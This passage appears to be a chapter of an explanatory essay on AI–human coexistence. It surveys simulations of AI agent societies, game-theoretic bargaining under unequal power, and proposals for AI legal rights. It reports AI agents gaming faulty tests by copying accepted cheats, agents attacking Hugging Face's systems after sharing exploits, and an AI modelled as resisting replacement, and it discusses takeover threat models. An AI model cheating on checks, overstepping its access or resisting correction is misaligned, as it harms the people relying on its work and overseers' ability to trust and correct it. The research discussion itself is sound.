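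These results are harder to turn into a number for whole societies. Ten rounds give people little time to build courts, form factions or pass a grudge on to their children. Volunteers have agreed to follow the experimenter's instructions, and experimenters often exclude those who can't understand the game. Andre and colleagues note that 85% of the earlier studies in one large review relied mostly on students. A free rider in these games also can't do much harm. A player who keeps 20 tokens deprives each of the others of 8, but can't take the tokens they kept, drive them out or stop the experimenter from paying them.

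The groups in these experiments are also too small to show what happens when 1% of people refuse to cooperate, because the smallest possible minority in a group of four is 25%. Roughly 1% of Swedes accounted for most of the country's convictions for violence.

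## Simulated societies of AI agents

Researchers can run a simulated society for many generations and choose its members' values, which they can't do with people. In *Interactive Alignment*, the Princeton economist Chassang (2026) used simulations to study whether AI agents would keep providing for humans while competing with each other. The simulations are set in a future where AI agents do all the productive work and decide who gets what, and humans choose only the agents' initial values.

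### The farming game

Half of the agents in Chassang's model grow barley and half grow hops. In each round, every barley farmer meets a random hops farmer, and if both agree to trade, each gets some beer. Each farmer then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die and new ones replace them. A farmer's chance of winning a new farm is proportional to its investment, and the new farm inherits the winner's values.

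Humans in this game only receive beer, so a farmer gains nothing by sending it to them. Suppose half of the farmers are altruists who send half of their beer to humans, and the rest are selfish and send none. If everyone trades with everyone, an altruist invests half as much as a selfish farmer, so altruists win only a third of the new farms. If 40% of farms die in each round, altruists fall from 50% of the population to 43% after one round and 37% after two.

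This problem is harder than the public goods game because what farmers give away doesn't benefit other farmers. A population of altruistic farmers grows more slowly than a selfish one, however well its members cooperate. The altruists' only defence is that farmers can see each other's values before trading and refuse partners they disapprove of.

### Rules that unravel and rules that hold

A population is evolutionarily stable if it returns to its earlier state after a few mutants with different values appear. A population of altruists is not stable, because a selfish mutant trades as much as the altruists do and invests more.

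If the altruists adopt a rule against trading with anyone who doesn't share with humans, selfish mutants have no partners. But a mutant that shares and trades with anybody loses nothing, because nobody checks whether other farmers follow the rule. These tolerant farmers can accumulate until selfish ones have enough partners to grow. A second rule against trading with tolerant farmers has the same weakness, since nobody enforces that rule either. Chassang proves that this is true of any finite series of such rules. A wholly selfish population, by contrast, is stable, because a mutant that shares has less to invest and one that refuses selfish partners has nobody to trade with.

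A rule that covers itself closes the gap. Strict enforcers share with humans and refuse to trade with anyone whose rules are weaker than their own, including this one. A mutant that drops any part of the code can trade only with other mutants. If enforcers send a share s of their beer to humans, Chassang's proof implies that they can repel any group of mutants that makes up less than

(1 − s)/(2 − s)

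of the population. This is one-third if they send half of their beer, 47% if they send a tenth and only 9% if they send nine-tenths. The more the enforcers give to humans, the fewer dissenters they can survive.

### A hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang also simulated the game with 100 farms run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each farm had a short written constitution, which was also its only memory. After every round, the model revised each constitution based on that farm's results, with a one-in-four chance of first rewriting one principle from scratch. Forty farms died per round. Chassang ran ten 100-round simulations for each starting constitution.

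Every farm started with a principle of returning at least half of its beer to humans. Enforcers also refused partners who didn't commit to returning at least 40%, and strict enforcers refused partners who weren't selective in the same way about their own partners.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Units sent to humans | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
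| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Strict enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |

Enforcement helped, but strict enforcers sent humans barely more beer than ordinary enforcers did, because the strict enforcers' refusals to trade reduced total production. These figures are averages over a long decline, and in the last 20 rounds humans received about 6% of the beer under all three constitutions.

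The farms turned selfish gradually. Many constitutions still mentioned humans late in the simulation, but the commitments had become weaker or conditional, or had been replaced by notes about which seeds grew best. Farmers kept refusing a significant share of trades as punishment, even after they had largely stopped sharing, the norm that the punishment was supposed to protect.

### Why strict enforcers lose in the end

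The test of evolutionary stability introduces mutants only once. If new ones keep appearing, they may eventually exceed the one-third limit. Strict enforcers then do badly because they refuse most partners they meet and still give away half the beer they make.

Chassang works out the consequences for a population of N farms in which each is either a strict enforcer or selfish, and mutations in both directions are rare and equally common. With ten farms and s at 0.5, a single selfish mutant has about a 1 in 38 chance of taking over a population of enforcers. A single enforcer has a 1 in 19,683 chance of taking over a selfish population. The population therefore turns selfish 512 times as easily as it turns back, and in the long run the share of enforcers is

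(1 − s)^(N − 1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N − 1)]

or about 0.2%. Giving less only helps in small populations. If enforcers send humans just a tenth of their beer, their long-run share is 28% with ten farms but 0.003% with 100.

The long run can be extremely far off, though. By the same analysis, with 100 farms and s at 0.5, a lone selfish mutant has less than one chance in 100 million billion of taking over. If mutations were that isolated, strict enforcers could last longer than anyone would need. Their rapid decline in the simulation probably had more to do with how often the model rewrote the constitutions. Chassang chose high rates of death and rewriting to make the simulation cheaper, and points out that there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. Copying values more faithfully might therefore protect humans better than any trading rule, but Chassang didn't run the simulation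 with lower rates.

Chassang's remedy is pragmatic enforcers, farmers who share with humans and exclude others only when they form a large majority. Otherwise they behave like selfish farmers, so their numbers don't fall further when they are few. If they send humans half of their beer, they can start only once they make up at least two-thirds of the population. Chassang proves that when mutations are rare, a population of pragmatic and selfish farmers is entirely pragmatic at least half of the time. Humans still receive nothing whenever pragmatic farmers are below the threshold.

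In the gentler version that was simulated, farmers returned half of their beer if their partner had committed to sharing and 30% if not, and they relaxed their trading rules when the average share sent to humans fell below 40%. Humans received 33.0% of the beer, or 4,334 units, about a quarter more than under strict enforcement, but their share still declined over time. Pragmatic enforcers also did best with two other language models, although Chassang ran one of these, GPT-5 mini, only once for each version of the revision process.

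Chassang acknowledges that the scheme works only if farmers know each other's real constitutions. Production must also stay spread among many agents, because an agent that can make its own beer can ignore others' refusal to trade with it.

### Which values a community depends on

The farmers differed mainly in how much they gave to humans. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied ten values, including benevolence, tradition and power, in communities of 25 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They emphasised or suppressed a value by adding text to the agents' instructions.

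Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day to survive and started with enough for roughly a week. Three factories could produce at most 25 units a day between them, and only if enough agents worked together. Agents could also explore, send messages, give resources away, merge factories, invest in creating a new agent, or attack each other. An attacker with two more units than its target had an 88% chance of killing it and taking everything it owned.

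Communities collapsed quickly when the agents lacked benevolence or a concern for security. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, while emphasising conformity made almost no difference. Suppressing tradition produced a brief boom. Emphasising tradition slightly reduced population growth but made agents cooperate more and share resources more equally.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well a community could absorb shocks by estimating the gap between the population at which it tended to settle and the lower one at which it tipped into collapse. The gap was 19 residents in an unmodified community and only about 5 in one without benevolence. Power was strongly associated with betrayal and deception (a correlation of 0.87 for each), yet suppressing it also made communities more fragile, reducing the gap to about 11.

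In most of these experiments every agent received the same instructions, so the communities that collapsed for lack of benevolence were as uniform in their values as the ones that survived. Zhang and colleagues also tested mixed communities. The population changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, and when about three-quarters were instructed to value power. These figures are rough because they tested only five proportions, with few runs of each.

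Benevolence probably mattered so much because nothing else restrained the agents. Attackers lost nothing when an attack failed, and the rules provided no police or courts. Honeybees, by contrast, keep order mainly through policing. The community might have survived with far less benevolence if it had punished attackers, but the study didn't test this. Zhang and colleagues describe the setting as a stress test that doesn't predict how richer or better-governed societies would behave.

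### Good agents in bad positions

Even if no agent's values change, a group can settle on a position that its members wouldn't choose alone. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a choice between two opinions, such as globalism and nationalism. The researchers repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it what all the others currently supported and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier turns and heard no arguments.

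Across nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the results fitted one formula. If m is the share of the group that supports opinion A minus the share that supports B, the chance that an agent chooses A is

½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures how far they lean towards A to begin with.

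Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, so the group tends to drift towards A. But if 90% of the group supports B, an agent chooses A only 6% of the time, and the group stays with B for a very long time even though every member leans towards A. If h were 0.4, the group would drift back to A. A group can therefore get stuck on the option its members lean away from when conformity is strong and the lean is weak.

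Many combinations of model and topic fell in the range where this can happen, though the proportion varied a lot between models. When the researchers added agents that stubbornly supported one opinion and later removed them, some groups kept the new opinion. A small minority of stubborn agents was sometimes enough to cause this lasting change. On other questions, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the group always returned to its original preference. The hypothetical town divided by a scandal got stuck in the same way.

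In this study, "misaligned" only means that a group holds the opposite of the view the same model favours when a group starts evenly divided. That view needn't be harmful, since one of the pairs the agents chose between was cats and dogs. The agents had no stake in the answer and no reason to choose except the list of other agents' choices, and the two leading commercial models were small versions with little or no time to reason. An agent might be harder to sway if the majority wanted it to do something it regarded as wrong.

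### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents would cheat when their instructions clearly prohibited it. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. Across 17 experiments, Vaid tested 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round.

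Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat and the reviewer's verdict still cheated.

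Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. The planted cheat was only 0.4% of the population, but no network was run without one, so it is unclear how much of the cheating it caused. On the second problem, none of the other agents cheated.

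The weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, stayed the same throughout, but the agents' beliefs about what was allowed probably changed. In their written reasoning, they often justified copying an earlier cheat by saying it had been accepted. Telling lone agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted also raised the number that cheated, from 4 in 68 to 30. The earlier cheat may also have shown agents how to cheat, which would explain why many copied it even when it had been rejected. In either case, agents can start behaving badly together without their values moving further from ours.

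Warnings worked if they came before the system marked a cheat as accepted. When a cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents copied it if no one warned them, 12 did so after one honest teammate warned them, and 2 after two warnings. Once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

The choice of model mattered even more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. These rates are for particular model versions and tasks, and developers replace models every few months.

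### From simulated agents to real incidents

Values are easy to assign in these studies because they are mostly text in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues concede that such instructions produce temporary tendencies, and that changing one value may also change others. A model told to care less about benevolence may be acting out its idea of a ruthless character. An AI with ruthless aims of its own might behave differently, for example by cooperating until betrayal served its aims better.

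Chassang's small simulated world also excludes some things that could go wrong, since farmers can't steal beer, lie about their constitutions or learn to brew alone. Humans in the game can't reward the farmers who treat them well, either. If humans could offer something useful in return for beer, farmers might gain at least as much from sharing as they give up. The model therefore shows how quickly competition can eliminate kindness to humans when kindness brings no benefit and agents keep rewriting their own principles, but it doesn't show that competition must do so.

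In a real incident in 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after sharing discoveries and exploits on a message board they had set up. Chassang quotes one agent's reasoning from an independent investigation: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent called what its peers were doing clearly unethical and declined to join. Chassang sees ideas competing and spreading in this incident much as the farmers' values do in the simulations, although there was no sign that the agents had made full copies of themselves.

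It is hard to tell from the incident how much the agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents would probably have found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents that would have misbehaved anyway. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat. They are good evidence that exposure can cause cheating, but they don't measure how much it contributed to the attack.

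### Does undecidability make misalignment unavoidable?

One response is to stop trying to align every agent and instead rely on agents to restrain each other. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue for this in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (PNAS Nexus, 2026) because they think perfect alignment is mathematically impossible.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues rely on two theorems. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The researchers infer that a sufficiently general AI will meet questions it can't settle by proof, fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, and so behave unpredictably. Any system built to control it would have the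 same limitation, so they conclude that nobody can guarantee its alignment.

Turing's theorem, however, rules out only a single method that works for every program. We can still know how some programs behave. For example, a program that prints "hello" and then ends will certainly stop. Developers don't need a method that can judge every possible AI, since they can choose to build an AI whose important properties they can check.

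Some limits on a system can also be proved even when its behavior is undecidable in general. For example, a computer that can run any program might be connected to a filter that lets through only the words "yes" and "no". Nobody can predict every answer, but anyone can prove that no other word will get through. This doesn't make the computer safe, because a wrong "yes" could still do harm.

An AI can be aligned even if no one can prove that it is. Gödel's unprovable statements are true, and an AI might likewise behave well forever without anyone being able to prove that it will. An AI could also admit when it can't settle a question. Even an incomplete checker can be reliable if it rejects everything it can't verify, though it would then reject some safe systems too.

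The theorems do rule out a universal test that certifies every safe AI and rejects every unsafe one. With current systems, the more ordinary difficulty is stating precisely what "aligned" means and understanding what training has produced. Even if perfect alignment is impossible, it may not be necessary, as Grace points out.

### Agents that keep each other in check

The proposal to use many different agents, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call "agentic neurodivergence", doesn't depend on the impossibility argument. Some agents might maximise welfare, others might follow strict rules or seek the truth, and none would dominate. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), the agents would check each other's extremes, and if one became harmful, others could counterbalance it.

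An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), adds a mathematical reason. If the agents are independent and have unrelated goals, the chance that all of them turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of five such agents has a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000.

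That figure holds only if the agents fail independently. If a flaw shared by all five has a 1% chance of making them harmful together, the risk is at least 1%, a thousand times higher. Agents trained on similar data may well share flaws, and the studies by De Marzo and Vaid show how agents can pull each other in the same direction. Vaid's networks all ran on one model, so a mixture that included models like Claude Opus 5.5 might have resisted that pull better. Shared biases weaken the case for competing advisers in the same way.

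Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their idea in ten ethical debates, running each once among commercial models and once among open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Challengers tried to push the models away from an emerging consensus. The commercial models mostly kept their positions, while the open ones changed position more often and expressed a wider range of views.

The team treats this openness to influence as a source of resilience. According to King's College London, the commercial models' rigidity would make them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. But if others can talk a model out of a bad position, they can usually talk it out of a good one too, and the open models' challengers were promoting contrarian or extreme arguments. The comparison is also uneven, because a human expert challenged the commercial models and two AI models challenged the open ones.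 The researchers measured shifts in opinion, tone and variety of ideas, but not whether any agent prevented another from doing harm, which is the proposal's claimed benefit.

Agents can disagree more easily than they can prevent harm. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five agents and 88% with 20. Diversity makes it less likely that all the agents fail together, but adding agents makes it more likely that at least one fails, and the others must then be able to stop it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to make unproven conjectures count as trivially true, and the trick spread through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Some of the agents reported the cheating, but Vaid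 notes that they had no tools to stop it.

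## The objection from unequal power

Nearly every arrangement described so far works because somebody can make a cheat worse off, by refusing to trade or by calling the police. If one side becomes so strong that neither threat affects it, everyone else loses the usual means of living with its values, even if those values haven't changed.

This worry is older than AI. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people have to make peace because they are roughly equal. He wrote that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or joining forces with others, so nobody is safe without an agreement.

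In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we wouldn't owe them justice, and they couldn't own property. He said this was plainly our situation with animals, and that Europeans had imagined themselves to be in the same position towards Native Americans. He also thought that men acting together were strong enough to tyrannise women, but that women could usually break up the alliance.

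Rawls later used the phrase "circumstances of justice" for the conditions that give people a reason to agree on rules. Two of them are that resources are moderately scarce and that nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest.

Yudkowsky expects AI to end that second condition. As Carlsmith describes his view, misaligned AI systems will be so much more powerful than humans that humans will have almost nothing to trade with them and no way to defend themselves. The systems might make deals with each other and live in comparative harmony, but humans would be too weak to be included. Carlsmith would dispute some of the details, but he finds it unsurprising that agents indifferent to you would treat you poorly if they held roughly all the power.

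Hume's creatures, who are too weak to resist their neighbours, might still be treated well, but only if those neighbours are kind. In Grace's terms, inequality shrinks the region where incentives work until only the region of acceptable values is left.

### What a fight is worth to each side

The usual reply is that even the strong lose something by fighting. Suppose two sides want the same prize, and the stronger would win a fight for it with probability p. Fighting costs the stronger side c and the weaker side k, both measured as shares of the prize. The stronger side can expect p − c from a fight, so it won't settle for less. The weaker side can expect 1 − p − k, so it will let the stronger side have as much as p + k. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives the stronger side a share between

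p − c and p + k

to a fight. These settlements make up the bargaining range. It is c + k wide, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything, however unequal the two sides are.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example with equal sides. A war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side therefore expects 40% of the original resources from fighting and should prefer any split that gives it more. The first row of the table shows this case.

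| Stronger side's chance of winning | Cost to stronger side | Cost to weaker side | Weaker side's share in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40% to 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% to 30% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0% to 2% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0% to 21% |

In the third row, the formula puts the stronger side's share between 0.98 and 1.29. A share can't exceed the whole prize, so the actual range is 98% to 100%. The weaker side expects −0.29 from a fight, so it would rather hand over everything than fight. The two sides remain at peace, but the weaker side may be living like an occupied country, which fails the definition of stable coexistence used here. If the prize includes the weaker side's food, that side may not survive even without a war.

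The most the weaker side can get is 1 − p + c. Its own losses don't appear in this formula, so it gains no leverage from how much a war would hurt it. It can do better only by improving its chance of winning or by increasing the stronger side's losses from a war, as in the last row. Salib and Goldstein mention the possibility of a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources an AI wants if it ever took over. This might work for a while, though it could go off by accident, and a sufficiently capable AI might disable it first.

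Differences in values affect the size of the prize. Suppose a war would cost the stronger side 10 units of resources. If it wants all 1,000 units in the world, c is only 0.01. If it wants just 20 of them, c is 0.5, and it has reason to accept about half of the 20 and leave the other 980 alone. A strong agent with modest wants is therefore much safer to live beside than one that can always use more, even if neither cares about its neighbours.

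The model doesn't determine which settlement the two sides reach. If the stronger side can name its terms, it can take everything in the third row's case, and how much it leaves the weaker side depends on its values. A dictator whose values gave our welfare a weight of 1% might leave us 1% of the world if returns diminish, or none of it if they don't, as with the agent that divided its budget between two goods.

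All this assumes that both sides agree on who would win and that the balance of power stays stable long enough for a deal to be worth keeping. The second assumption fails when power shifts rapidly.

### Cooperation between unequal players

In the repeated games described earlier, both players could hurt each other equally by ending their cooperation. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) gave some players more tokens each round and made some more productive, so their contributions grew more in the shared pot.

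Suppose two players are equally productive. Each token in the pot grows to 1.6 and the players split it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.8 and loses 0.2. If one player receives 80 tokens a round and the other 20, the richer player gains 16 a round by keeping everything. If the poorer player then stops contributing, the richer one loses 0.8 × 20, which is also 16, in every later round. The richer player therefore has just enough reason to cooperate, and only if another round is certain. If the ratio is above four to one, the poorer player has too little to withhold, and full cooperation cannot last, however patient the players are. If the chance of another round is only 50%, the limit falls to two to one.

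Hauser and colleagues prove that some limit of this kind exists for a wide class of public goods games. The limit is higher when the richer player is also the more productive one. If each token contributed by one player grows to 1.9 and each token contributed by the other grows to 1.3, the division of income that best supports cooperation gives the more productive player about 69%. By the same formula, that player can be up to 13 times as rich as the other before cooperation becomes impossible. If the less productive player is the richer one, they can be only about 2.7 times as rich.

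They tested this online with 436 people, who played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. Pairs did best when the more productive player was also the richer one. Most of the richer players then contributed the same proportion of their income as their partners, even when this meant giving three times as many tokens. When the less productive player was richer, that player often matched only the number of tokens the partner gave, and cooperation quickly broke down.

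A very capable AI would presumably be richer and more productive than we are, which is the favourable case. Some inequality may therefore do no harm, and equality isn't always best for cooperation. But a limit of 13 to one is small compared with the gap Yudkowsky has in mind. In this game, the rich player's contributions automatically benefit the poor one, and neither can take the other's tokens. An AI that could keep its discoveries to itself, or seize what it wanted, would have less reason to cooperate.

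### Treaties and battles in North America

White settlers could seize the land they wanted from Native Americans, and their advantage grew over time. *Raid or Trade?* (1994), by the economists Anderson and McChesney, models how the two sides chose between fighting over land and negotiating for it. According to The American Conservative's summary, disputes were more likely to turn violent when fighting became easier, for example because one side acquired better weapons. They were more likely to end in a bargain when negotiation was easy, for example because other tribes recognised a tribe's claim to its land.

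According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of *Raid or Trade?*, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, after which warfare became the main way of settling disputes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change somewhat later, with treaties far outnumbering battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840 and battles outnumbering treaties over the next three decades.

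The standing army established during the war with Mexico in the 1840s was part of the explanation. Before that, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Once soldiers did the fighting and taxpayers paid for it, the settlers who stood to gain risked and spent little themselves. People in that position will push for a war even when it would do the country as a whole more harm than good.

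A bargaining range exists whenever fighting would do both sides any harm, so its existence doesn't explain why less harmful fighting would lead to more of it. But the range narrows as the harm falls. Suppose the stronger side thinks it would win with probability 0.99 and the weaker side puts that probability at 0.9. If fighting would do each side harm equal to 0.1 of the value at stake, they can still find a settlement both prefer. If the harm to each is only 0.01, they can't, because the 0.09 gap between their estimates is wider than the range of 0.02.

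Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the government also used its military superiority to pay less for Native American land in treaties. The bargaining range predicts this for deals between very unequal sides.

Counts of treaties and battles can't isolate the effect of power, because the frontier was also moving west, the settler population was growing, and the tribes involved were changing. Many of the treaties also moved tribes off their land, so coexistence could fail through expulsion even in a decade with few battles. Even so, the settlers had wanted land all along, so their behaviour could have become far worse without much change in their values.

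### When one person can do enormous harm

Power can also make coexistence harder when many people gain it at once. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that scientists had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Even then, almost nobody would want to destroy a city. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks they plausibly make up more than one person in a million.

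With about 8 billion people alive, one in a million is 8,000 people. Today nearly all of them can do only limited damage, as is true of Sweden's persistently violent 1%. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people, as the devastation of civilisation. The table shows how many attackers it would take to kill that many, assuming no two killed the same person.

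| Deaths each attacker could cause | Attackers needed | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,000 | 1 in 670,000 |
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 10 million | 120 | 1 in 67 million |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |

A world with 8,000 such people could barely avoid devastation in the first row, but not in the second. By the last row, a society would need every member to be safe, which is nearly the standard that believers in value fragility set for AI. People's average values hardly matter, because the danger comes from the most extreme person with access to the technology.

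Making people somewhat nicer would therefore reduce the risk only slightly. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% to 10%, because we have little idea how destructive they will be. Suppose the number of attackers needed to destroy civilisation is equally likely to have any order of magnitude between 1 and 10,000. Reducing the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 people then saves civilisation only if the number needed lies between those two figures, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Ćirković has proposed shrinking the residual by deradicalising people. That would be worth doing for other reasons, and it would help more if only a few specialists could use the technology.

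Deterrence fails too, since these people would attack even if they were certain to get caught. Bostrom thinks a general solution would require extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines a world in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the recordings for suspicious activity. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's income. But it would give whoever controlled the system enormous power over everybody else, which is the kind of inequality that worried Hobbes and Hume. Bostrom acknowledges that such policing has very serious potential downsides, but he mostly doesn't discuss them.

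Values matter more when only a few actors have the dangerous capability. Bostrom also imagines two nuclear powers that could each win by striking first. He thinks the situation would be much less alarming if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of two governments is difficult, but easier than changing those of 8,000 unknown people.

### Why the strong might still obey the law

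Hanson's case for law seems to fail if AI systems can ignore our courts, as Grace at first thought. An AI would seemingly rob us as soon as our property was worth more to it than what it would give up by stealing it, including whatever we might produce if left alone. But Grace then noticed that this reasoning is about one powerful AI facing one person, and that applying it to many of each is an assumption.

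In a large group where nobody is stronger than everyone else combined, law works as a shared commitment to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. Someone who wants to rob a minority then has to persuade people who hold most of the group's power to change sides at about the same time. That is hard to organise secretly, because anyone who hears of the plan may report it, and the law may punish those who don't.

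Robbing a minority also sets a precedent. Suppose 100 equally strong AI systems own 90% of the world's wealth, or 0.9% each, and humans own the rest. If the systems take the humans' share and divide it equally, each rises to 1%. But they have shown that a majority can take everything from a minority, and each has to wonder whether it will be next. If the fights that follow destroy more than a tenth of their wealth, the average system ends up with less than the 0.9% it started with. If humans owned only 1% of the world's wealth, the average system would end up worse off if the fights destroyed more than a hundredth.

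This argument doesn't require the AI systems to care about us, and it doesn't depend directly on how much stronger they are. A wider power gap could even help, because our property would become a smaller and less tempting share of all property. The distribution of power among the AI systems matters more. If one system or a tight coalition became stronger than the rest combined, it could ignore the law. Three dominant systems could also conspire more easily than millions could.

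Grace also sees a danger in any obvious line through society. If everyone can see where the robbery would stop, people on the safe side of the line have no reason to fear the precedent, and each conspirator can expect the others to join. A wide variety of robots, and of mixtures of robot and human, would blur the line. Like Hanson, Grace also wants the same law for everyone and close ties between humans and robots. Such ties might break up an alliance of robots, as Hume thought women could break up the alliance of men.

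Under slavery in the American South, free people's property was fairly secure for generations while the law treated other people as property. The line between the two groups was clear enough that most free people didn't fear they would be next. The law governing animals is even more stable, because people don't worry that killing animals for food will put their own rights at risk. The line between humans and AI systems could become at least as clear as either of these. Grace's argument therefore gives the strong a good reason to have law among themselves, but a weaker reason to include us in it.

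### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems a stake in the law by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They argue that current law pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict because it treats the systems as property. A company that owns a system whose goals overlap 40% with its own has every reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%. The first system, if it could reason strategically, would have every reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

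They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which a side that attacks an unprepared opponent gets 5,000 points. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither attacks, each gets 3,000. A treaty not to attack would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. A right not to be shut down wouldn't be credible either, since it benefits AI systems at humans' expense and humans could later withdraw it.

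Ordinary contracts benefit both sides. In the model, each trade is worth 3 points to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 points it could have got by attacking. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so the law could deter it with fines. Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights that might upset the balance of power, including rights to self-improvement, unrestricted copying and broad privacy.

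This simple version ignores discounting. They say discounting would in general just mean that more trades were needed, but it can also mean that no number of trades is enough. With a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Parties who trade once a day meet that condition if they value next year at about 80% of this one, which isn't especially patient. If they trade once a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough.

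Suspicion can also defeat the scheme, since attacking remains the best response to an attack. Suppose future trade is worth 5,100 points. An AI that sees more than a 9% chance of humans attacking does better to attack first. If trade is worth 10,000 points, the AI does better to keep the peace unless it puts the chance of a human attack above 83%. Trade therefore has to be much better than conquest before nervous parties can rely on it.

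The evidence that trade promotes peace comes mostly from parties that were closer in power. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the idea that commerce gives people a stake in peace, but they don't show whether it still does when one side could easily take everything.

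Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI systems of moderate power, a broad category covering any system that we can't reliably control and that can't reliably overpower us. They accept that rights will do no good if humans have nothing left to sell. But they think our labour could keep its value even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer named Alice earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour but charges only $300. Alice hires Betty, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings.

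In the same example, a wider gap could hurt Betty. If Alice learns to do her taxes in 30 seconds, that time is worth only $8.33 to her, and she won't pay Betty more than that. Betty still has a comparative advantage, but she may not be able to live on it. If Alice also becomes 60 times as productive in her legal work, she will again pay up to $500. A growing gap is therefore harmless to Betty only if Alice's productivity in her main work grows at least as fast as her productivity at Betty's job.

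Humans also use resources that an AI might want. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful about an AI short of computer chips, because people don't need chips to live. Such an AI might pay people to maintain its servers and spend the time saved on work it valued more. But making and running more chips takes energy, land and materials, so an AI that always wants more chips may eventually run short of something people need.

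### The comparison with population growth

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies differently. If adding powerful agents with other values makes your situation worse, then ordinary population growth should be bad for you, because it adds people who don't share your exact values and reduces your share of power. Yet few of us would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The commenter concludes that something is wrong with the argument, and doubts that it would be worse to live among 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AI systems.

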